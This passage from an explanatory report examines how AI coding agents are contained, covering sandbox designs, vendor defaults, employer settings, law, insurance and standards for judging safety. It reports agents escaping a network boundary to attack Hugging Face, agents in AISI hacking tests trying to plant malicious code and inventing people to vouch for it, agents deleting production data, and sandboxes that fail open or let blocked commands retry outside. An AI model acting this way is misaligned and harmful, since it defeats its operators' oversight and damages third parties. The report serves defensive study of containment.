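| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |

The boundary had therefore failed more than once before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Stopping the tests for longer on 5 July might have prevented the attack even with the same sandbox.

Some boundaries did hold. The agents took control of one customer's container at the cloud company Modal through a service the customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison, said the company's own isolation was not compromised.

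### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

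The agents ran inside virtual machines, and none escaped or tried to. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking to find the limits of what the models could do. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a project maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

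AISI's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the same rate applied to ordinary coding, a developer who ran five sessions a day would see an unsanctioned attack roughly every two and a half days, which is plainly not what happens. There are several reasons why AISI's figure doesn't carry over:

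- The agents' job was to hack, and their usual filters were off.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
- The runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files online, and agents in later runs found and used them.
- Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one model. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. A different mix of models would have produced a different total.

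Anthropic's figures vary even more with the conditions. Its July review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulation with a similar open connection and no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. None of these rates can be used to predict how an agent will behave on a coding task such as repairing auth.ts.

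Unsanctioned actions are very likely much rarer in ordinary use, but each could do more damage. AISI's agents had to find or create accounts, whereas a developer's agent may start with the password to a production database.

### Weak sandboxes or strong agents

Ptacek, who blamed OpenAI's sandboxes in July, also believed that a freely available model from 2025, in a program built for hacking, could escape in the same way and break into most networks. If he was right, we can learn little about the newest models from the incident. He offered no test, but OpenAI could run one by putting an older model in a copy of the same environment.

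The chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running coding agents, makes a more detailed case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The article rates OpenAI's sandbox on a published scale, where a boundary scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure that software, and 4 if what it protects isn't in the sandbox at all. The network boundary scores 2. The article concedes that OpenAI disclosed too little publicly to score most of the other layers.

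OpenAI's technical report supports much of this criticism. Many agents shared one credential for the package service. The service let them write to it as well as download from it, and it had its own internet connection. Two agents took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandboxes. Afterwards, OpenAI put all of these workloads in microVMs, removed the package service, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the workloads. Others had recommended virtualization and tight network limits well before July.

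However, the scale counts the risk of exfiltration as addressed if the limits on files, network and credentials each score at least 2. The network boundary that failed at OpenAI would have met the network requirement.

Others put more weight on the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models can find new flaws, and never to rely on a single control. On this view, an agent that is good enough at finding flaws could escape through any service it is allowed to use. Green has the same worry about shared services.

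AISI's runs are some of the best evidence that the choice of model affects containment. AISI ran seven models under similar conditions, and nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions involved Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because later agents copied earlier ones, and it measures a model's tendency to break rules as much as its skill.

Neither explanation covers every case. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques against the companies they attacked, and an agent with a valid password needs no technique, so weak boundaries explain those incidents well. At OpenAI, the agents had to find previously unknown flaws, so their ability mattered too. Ptacek and Coder's chief executive are probably right that a better sandbox would have changed the outcome. But whether a sandbox is good enough depends on the agent inside it, and a setup that was adequate last year may not be now.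 AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

OpenAI also argues that customers have protections its test agents lacked. In a later evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records from the incident. It says Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but gives no rate. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when tens of thousands of agents are running.

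### What a stricter setup would have stopped

Preventing most of these incidents would not have taken away anything the agents needed, so safety and capability are not always in conflict.

| Case | A stricter setup | What the agent would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | No right to delete production tables during the freeze | Nothing it needed |
| PocketOS | Production keys kept out of the code | Apparently nothing it needed |
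| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access, as planned | Nothing, since the exercises were meant to run offline |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Packages installed in advance, with no shared service | The ability to install a package nobody had foreseen |
| AISI | Permission to download from listed sites, but not to post | Some of the freedom a real attacker has |

The first three rows are ordinary applications of least privilege. They still take work, because someone has to notice the key in the code or check that a supposedly closed connection is closed. Anthropic and its partner both failed to check the connection.

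The Hugging Face case involves a trade-off because some of OpenAI's tests needed packages, and installing them in advance works only if somebody knows which ones the agent will need. A compromise would be to give each agent its own read-only copy of the package collection, with no connection to the internet. The agent could still install most libraries, but it couldn't leave messages in the copy for other agents. The agent might still find a flaw in the software that serves the copy, but that flaw alone would not give it internet access.

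AISI faced a harder choice, because it wanted to know what a model could do with the internet access a human attacker has. An attacker can post messages and create accounts, so a test that forbids these actions measures a narrower set of capabilities. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, which should keep the tests more realistic than cutting the agents off from the internet.

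In every case where an agent clearly deleted something, it could have done its task without permission to delete what was lost. Baude's notes needed new page numbers, and a mode that allows editing but not deletion, like the one in Claude Cowork, would have been enough. If an agent's job were to remove old tables from a production database, the owner would have to rely on a careful review beforehand or a backup that the agent couldn't reach. In none of these cases was deletion the agent's job, perhaps because removing the wrong table during such a job would look like an ordinary programming mistake and never make the news.

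## Who decides how much an agent may do

andybak claimed that people will choose capability "if given the choice". Often somebody else has chosen first. The vendor sets the defaults, an employer may lock them, and the company that trained the model decides whether to release it at all.

### What vendors choose by default

A developer who installs a coding agent and changes nothing gets the limits its vendor picked. These differ a good deal between three products:

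| Product | Sandbox for commands | Who reviews riskier actions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (June 2026) | On, with writes limited to the workspace and no network | The user | May not work inside some containers |
| Claude Code (October 2026) | Off | An automatic reviewer on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and the user on Enterprise plans | Unavailable on native Windows |
| Zed's own agent (since version 1.14) | On, with writes limited to the project and no network | The user | Doesn't cover file editing or agents from other companies |

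Codex and Zed confine the agent's commands first and ask the user when the agent requests more access. By default, Claude Code relies on a second model's judgement, which Anthropic describes as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

A sandbox that is on by default may not apply to every agent or environment. Zed lets users connect outside agents to its editor, but its sandbox doesn't cover them, so someone running Claude Code inside Zed presumably gets Claude Code's default. When Codex can't create its sandbox inside a container, OpenAI advises using the container as the boundary and running Codex with full access. That is sensible if the container is well isolated, which the developer has to ensure.

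Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents in versions released up to July. Five of them (Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw) had no built-in sandbox. A sixth, Hermes, can run commands in a container or on another machine, but doesn't isolate commands it runs directly on the user's machine. For Claude Code, they read a circulated copy of the source, which could have been out of date, but Anthropic's documentation from October confirms that its sandbox is off by default.

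Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code, so their developers evidently had the resources to build a sandbox but used them for other work. OpenCode, for example, analyses each shell command to work out which files it would touch, but by default allows most actions inside the project without asking. Pi's developers left a sandbox out on principle, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is reasonable, but it leaves Pi's users to start with no boundary at all.

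Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of coding agents from April and July 2026 and found vendors copying each other's safeguards. Codex gained an automatic reviewer similar to Claude Code's, and a planning mode in which the agent can only read spread from two of the four model developers' agents to all four. If users always preferred fewer restrictions, competition should push vendors to remove them, so the copying suggests that users sometimes accept restrictions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer also saves users interruptions. Zed's decision to turn on its sandbox for everybody is better evidence, since the sandbox blocks network access that an agent previously had.

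Vendors can also remove some choices. Hermes blocks a dozen kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing the whole disk, even in bypass mode. It also locks the bypass setting at startup, so a hijacked agent can't turn bypass mode on later.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

A safeguard that can't start has to either stop the work, which engineers call failing closed, or let it continue unprotected, which they call failing open. By default, Anthropic lets Claude Code fail open. If a user turns the sandbox on but the machine runs an unsupported operating system or lacks software the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. This could easily happen on Linux, where the user has to install two packages for the sandbox to work.

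GitLab, a service for storing and building software, has the same default for agents that run on its build machines. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that if the sandbox is missing or lacks the privileges to start, the agent runs without it. None of the network rules then apply, so the agent can reach anything the build machine can. GitLab prints a warning in the job's log, but these agents are meant to work unattended, and people have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeded.

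GitLab's stated reason is to keep the agents running. This is the choice andybak expected, but here the vendor makes it. A project's owner may believe the network rules are still in force.

Suppose a company has 200 developers and the sandbox can't start on ten of their machines. If it fails open, ten people work unprotected and have no reason to complain. If it fails closed, all ten will probably complain on the first morning, which also shows an administrator where the problem is.

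An administrator can set GitLab to block an agent from running without its sandbox, and projects can't override this setting. But GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation when a project uses its own system image or setup script, because the project then supplies the sandbox program that GitLab checks for. GitLab suggests putting a firewall on the build machine or around the job, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

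Claude Code's sandbox can also let commands out when it is working as designed. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside. Anthropic says the user gets a prompt in manual mode and the reviewer decides in auto mode, but in bypass mode the retry normally runs without approval. Using bypass mode with only the built-in sandbox therefore contains the agent much less than a developer might think. A "strict" setting turns off these retries, and Agent Safehouse avoids the problem by enclosing the whole agent.

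### What employers can lock

Anthropic offers employers managed settings, which neither a developer's own settings nor a project's can override. An employer can send them from Anthropic's servers or install them with the software it uses to manage company computers. For companies that require a sandbox, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* recommends three managed settings that turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid retrying commands outside it.

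An employer can enforce an on/off setting more easily than a list of commands. In June 2026, developers could still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code combined their list with the employer's. By October, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to ignore additions from a project's files if the employer had forbidden retries. This change protects developers who open a malicious project, as well as employers.

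Codex is stricter about new options. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, an administrator lists the permission sets that staff may select, and Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. An employer who listed only forbidden sets would have to check every update for new sets.

GitLab lets an administrator decide whether projects may add to the list of permitted internet addresses. In the strict mode, projects can only tighten the network rules. GitLab also has separate rules that allow, forbid or require approval for each of an agent's tools, but *Agent tool governance* says they don't apply to agents on build machines, which run with nobody watching. An employer who relied on those rules would have the least control over these agents.

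Managed settings also depend on who controls the computer. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* warned in April that people with administrator rights on a machine their employer doesn't manage could alter Claude Code itself. Anthropic says installing the settings through device management is safer because the operating system can stop the user from editing the file. But those settings don't reach sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines, so an employer may need both methods.

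The larger limit is that each vendor's settings control only that vendor's product. Staff who find Claude Code too restrictive can install OpenCode unless something else stops them. Switching is also getting easier. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. They also describe Omnigent, a program from the data company Databricks that applies one set of rules to many vendors' agents. However, a developer can still start an agent outside it.

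Employers have more control over things that every agent needs. If the production database accepts connections only from approved machines, and nobody's laptop holds its password, a developer's choice of agent matters much less. A firewall on the company network has a similar effect, at least while people are connected to that network.

Employers don't always choose caution either. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Without auto mode's reviewer, those engineers would realistically have worked with no review at all, so a more permissive official setting may well have made Gusto's agents safer.

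### What AI developers do with their own choice

The companies that train the models face a similar trade-off, with more money at stake. Axios reported that in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported a wider pause in September, which covered other training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

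OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch for safety, so "always" isn't literally true. But it acted after its agents had done damage, including to its own systems, and while the public was watching. The shelved model's fault would also have bothered customers, who rarely want an agent that does things they didn't authorize. OpenAI's decisions are therefore good evidence that a developer will slow down for a danger it has seen, but poor evidence that it would do the same for dangers that are still hypothetical or fall mainly on others.

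In February, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race may reasonably think that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company reasons that way, none will stop, even if all would prefer to develop AI more slowly.

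This supports andybak more than a single risky release would, because Anthropic changed its rule in advance for a whole class of cases. It doesn't establish andybak's "always", though, because Anthropic still paused some work after withdrawing its promise to pause. In August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two decisions are compatible, because a temporary halt to selected work sets a company back much less than stopping development while competitors continue.

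Neither case involves users choosing settings, but both suggest that what a developer gives up for safety depends on how visible the danger is and what its competitors are doing. A rule that binds all developers would remove the pressure from competitors.

### Law, liability and insurance

No EU or US law requires coding agents to run in a sandbox. Several binding rules either affect the companies that make agents or determine who pays when an agent causes harm.

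Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. These duties concern the model more than an agent's settings on a programmer's laptop. The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring and education, so they usually don't apply to an agent that repairs ordinary software. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

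The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more. From December 2027 it will generally require software sold in the EU, probably including coding agents that people install, to have secure default settings. A regulator could then ask whether an agent whose sandbox is off by default or fails open meets the requirement. The answer isn't obvious, since a vendor could argue that an automatic reviewer is secure enough.

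The EU has also extended strict product liability to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The law covers lost data only if the person didn't use it for professional purposes. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might have a claim, but a company in SaaStr's position would have to rely on its contract or other law.

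In the US, the main AI safety laws come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the deletion of a start-up's database would fall far below the threshold.

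California's Assembly Bill 316 also applies to smaller losses. Under the law, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a company that gave an agent the power to delete a customer's records can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault.

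The other American measures are voluntary. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST has also proposed work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do, which would help with least privilege. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reports that nobody can enforce it in court.

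Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight later. A customer can require a NIST standard in a contract, and a court may treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. NIST's work therefore matters more than its voluntary status suggests, but only once there is a finished standard.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. If a policy covers any damage by an agent at a flat price, the policyholder has less reason to keep the agent restricted. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging less when the agent runs in a sandbox that fails closed. Some insurers may exclude the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for the harm itself, which should make it more careful,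 unless the damages are more than it can pay. In that case, the people it harmed bear the remaining loss.

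## What would count as a solution

An insurer that charges less for careful use, or a court that asks whether a company was careful enough, has to decide how safe a coding agent must be. So does anyone who claims that containment can or can't be solved. People in this debate use at least five standards, listed here from strictest to loosest:

1. No harmful action is possible. andybak seems to have had this in mind, and undecidability rules it out for any boundary that also lets all harmless work through.
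2. Somebody has proved a stated property under stated assumptions. Researchers in formal verification use this standard, and CaMeL's guarantee that planted text can't add steps to a plan is of this kind.
3. The worst-case loss has a cap. zmmmmm's $50 balance is an example, and Anthropic describes its engineers' task as working out how to "cap the blast radius".
4. The failure rate is below a target. Aviation regulators set such targets. AI companies publish failure rates too, but seldom say what rate would be low enough.
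5. The system is safer than what it replaces. Anthropic used this standard to justify making auto mode the default.

A setup can meet one standard and still fail a looser one. For example, an agent on a three-dollar rented server might wreck it every week, which is a high failure rate but with a low cap on the loss.

### What a proof covers

Hazmat is a free tool that runs a coding agent under a separate account on the user's computer, where it can reach the project folder but not the user's keys. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, about 5.5% of the tool's code is a specification in TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough for a computer to check. The computer searches the states the described system can reach for one that breaks a rule. An entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Hazmat* (2026) gives a total of more than 44,795 states across nine specifications, which cover areas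 such as the order of the setup steps and the sandbox policy.

On that basis the project calls its design verified. But the program that people install is separate from the design, and Help Net Security notes that it has its own bugs. If the design forbids the agent to read SSH keys but a programmer mistypes the key folder's name in the program, the design would still pass every check.

A proof also covers only the properties somebody chose to state. Hazmat's April instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, advertise "full productivity without the risk", but later say that the agent can send data to almost any web address over an encrypted connection. A hijacked agent could therefore upload the project's source code even if the design and the program were both flawless. OpenClaw's *formal verification* describes similar checks on that agent more carefully, stating that a pass doesn't imply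 security beyond the model's assumptions and the states the computer explored.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) narrowed the gap between design and program. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, in a language that checks proofs and turns the checked code into a working program. Their proof assumes that the AI model may request any action, and shows that the framework still produces only effects the policy allows. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model being well trained or aligned.

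The proof assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework's list of actions, which is hard to ensure with a coding agent. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", most of what the command does happens in the operating system, which the proof doesn't cover. The owner could replace the shell with narrower actions such as "run the project's tests", but the agent can edit the tests to run other code. Moon and Varshney recommend adding an ordinary sandbox for whatever happens below the framework. Nobody has proved those sandboxes correct, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

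Proof is probably most useful for small, rarely changed components that everything else relies on, such as the rule a credential proxy uses to decide which requests get the real key. Anthropic's own proxy failed while the standard components around it held, so custom code like this seems a good place to start.

### Capping the loss

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident. It should expect ten incidents a year, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The company would almost certainly fail any standard that requires no incidents.

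If no incident can cost more than $50, ten incidents a year cost at most $500. A year with 20 or more incidents would occur only about once in three centuries, and 20 would still cost at most $1,000. If each session saves $20 worth of time, as in the earlier model, the company gains $2 million a year, so a $500 loss would not be a reason to give up the agents.

These figures are based on the assumption that incidents are independent, which is reasonable for mistakes but not for attacks. One instruction planted in a popular library could hijack 1,000 sessions in a week, and at $50 per session the losses would total $50,000. The company therefore needs a limit on the whole cloud account as well as on each session.

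The result is very different if each session can reach the only copy of the customer database and any incident destroys it. The database then has a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the year. To raise that to 99%, the company would have to cut the incident rate a thousandfold, to about 1 in 10 million sessions. It would also struggle to show that it had succeeded. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, it would need about 30 million sessions without an incident. That would take this company 300 years, and the model would change long before then.

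Removing the agent's access to the database might take an afternoon. If the agent needs that access, a backup it can't delete provides much of the same protection, because deleted data can be restored. At $3,000 per restoration, ten incidents a year would cost $30,000, which is unpleasant but affordable for a company gaining $2 million.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to whole models. It did not release Claude Mythos Preview widely in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great. It expects that wider release of similarly capable models will become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems, though it accepts that some risk will remain.

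### Losses that money can't cap

Leaked secrets don't fit this scheme well. The owner can cancel a stolen key, so the loss depends largely on how quickly somebody notices. But once a patient's medical history leaks, there is no way to cancel it, and any number of people may read it and use it indefinitely. The owner can still limit how much leaks, since an agent with access to 200 patients' records can leak only those 200. This caps the number of patients affected, but converting that cap into dollars would mean putting a price on a disclosure they never agreed to.

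Harm to third parties is similarly hard to cap. A $50 limit on a cloud account restricts what the owner can be charged, but a malicious package costs almost nothing to publish and can damage every machine that installs it. Insurance doesn't cap the harm either. If an agent does $3 million of damage under a policy with a $1 million limit, the insurer pays at most $1 million and somebody else bears the rest.

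For these harms, the owner has to limit access or actions directly. An agent that can't publish packages, email strangers or open customer records can't do much harm to outsiders during its session. The code it writes may still harm them later, and no setting on the agent limits the damage from a security flaw in a product with a million users.

### Rates and comparisons

A target failure rate suits small, frequent failures if everyone agrees on what to count. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. The success rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. A company with a target of 1% could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on whether it counted attempts or attackers. It should count attackers for a public project that anyone can send text to.

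A comparative standard does not require choosing a target. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts" and reported that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. Someone choosing between the two needs this comparison. It would make little sense to reject auto mode for the dangerous commands it missed and return to manual review, which missed far more.

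The standard is weak because its baseline can be very poor. Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on, so a vendor could make its reviewer look better by comparing it with people who are more tired. Beating inattentive approval also doesn't show how auto mode compares with a sandbox, which many users could turn on instead or as well. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk", so it isn't claiming to meet the strictest standard.

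### One ordinary setup

Consider a developer whose agent can write only inside the project folder. Its commands have no network access, the machine holds no production credentials, and the developer copies the project to another machine every evening. This is close to Codex's default with a backup added. It does well by some standards and badly by others:

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
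| No harmful action is possible | Fails | The agent can delete the day's work or write a security flaw |
| Proof of a stated property | Fails for now | The operating system blocks connections, but nobody has proved that it always will |
| Capped loss | Passes during the session | The agent can destroy about a day's work |
| Failure rate below a target | Unknown | Vendors don't publish incidents per session for setups like this |
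| Safer than what it replaces | Depends on the comparison | It almost certainly beats bypass mode on an unprotected laptop, but may not beat having no agent |

Apache Magpie, an open-source project, recommends a comparable arrangement for Claude Code. Its *secure agent setup* says that the arrangement "does not eliminate that risk; it reduces it to the project tree". The project therefore claims only to limit the possible loss to the project's own files.

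The pass holds only while the kernel and the sandbox policy, which are both prone to flaws, work correctly, and only until the code leaves the folder. After that, safety depends on how well somebody reviewed the code.

Opening the network or adding a token that can push to the main branch would also remove the cap. The verdict therefore applies only to one developer's setup on one day, and a vendor can't promise the same for a product that people will configure in thousands of ways.

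### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power have to justify systems that nobody can prove safe. One method is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case needs a standard to argue for, so it isn't a sixth standard itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

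The developer in the example could write a short one. The claim would be that no session can destroy more than a day's work. The argument would rest on the evening backup and the limits on writing and network access. As evidence, the developer could run a daily test that tries to write outside the folder and connect to the internet, and could restore a backup once a month to check that it works.

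A reviewer would then look for gaps. For example, if a file-sharing service copies the project folder to colleagues' machines, a deletion spreads to them too, and the claim is false. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that someone else can find such a mistake before the agent does.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed something similar for the company's most advanced models. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each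 new level of capability.

The stronger parts of the proposal concern who can stop a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the documents, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would use models from training to attack the sandboxes and would store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

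A rule like this might have helped in July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of its package service, and a manager with a veto could have asked what had changed. But the reviewers that IT之家 lists are OpenAI's own research, safety and science leaders, who may all want the run to go ahead. The Indian Express also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The July attack arose from a test of hacking ability, so it isn't clear that the guidelines would have applied.

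OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. The paper also says that it is responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. These are sensible conclusions to draw from July, but outsiders haven't read the safety cases and so can't judge them.

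### Comparing one sandbox with another

Most developers will never commission a safety case. They have to choose between products that all call themselves sandboxes, and simonw complained on Hacker News that they have no good way to do it. Vendors' own comparisons don't help much. In the table from Hazmat's instructions, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, Hazmat gets a tick in all nine rows. Anthropic's open-source sandbox gets no tick in the row for using a particular Mac firewall. Yet it blocks network access by default, while Hazmat lets the agent connect to almost any website, so a buyer worried about leaks could easily pick the less restrictive product.

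georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* introduces a more neutral method, the scale that Coder's chief executive applied to OpenAI's sandbox. It divides protection into seven layers and scores each from 0 to 4 for how hard the protection is to bypass. A separate score from 0 to 3 records how finely the owner can adjust it. The strength scores for two products show why the layers are useful. E2B is a cloud service that runs agents' code in microVMs.

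| Layer | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 |
| Limits on memory, processing and disk | 4 | Not covered |
| Files | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Control over particular actions | Not covered | 2 |
| Logs | 1 | 2 |

E2B uses microVMs, but it isn't safer than Claude Code in every respect. It scores lower on the network, and its agent can freely read whatever secrets the owner gives it. georgebuilds calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials "a false sense of security", and the earlier examples of leaked keys support this view.

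The scores are less reliable than the method. Under its full rules, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives any protection with an escape hatch a score of at most 1. Claude Code's sandbox has an escape hatch unless the owner chooses the strict setting, because Claude can retry blocked commands outside the sandbox. The 3s in the table therefore seem to describe Claude Code with the strict setting on, which few buyers will have after a normal installation.

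The taxonomy also includes advice for buyers to combine products and take the higher score at each layer. This is reasonable if the products work together, but they may not. NVIDIA warns that sandboxes can weaken without notice inside a container, so two products that each score 3 alone could score lower together.

Coder's chief executive, writing in TechRadar, likes the taxonomy but points out two omissions. It has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen credentials. It also scores the quality of logs but not how soon a person learns that something is wrong. Both gaps matter for limiting a loss that grows until somebody notices. The scores also don't show how much is at stake, since a 1 for credentials may be harmless with a test password and ruinous with the key to a production database.

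Most of the scores come from reading documentation, according to TechRadar, and *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* warns against treating such scores as a security audit. The project also supplies a program that tests a real sandbox. So far, though, the project has made more progress on comparing documentation than on the tests simonw wanted.

Some of the missing tests are easy to run. Hazmat comes with a demonstration that takes about a minute: a command writes a file to a throwaway project, then fails to read a private key outside it. A buyer could repeat this test in any product using a decoy key, try to reach an outside website, and start the agent without the sandbox's required software to see whether it refuses to run. These checks would detect a sandbox that was never switched on, though not an unknown flaw in the kernel.
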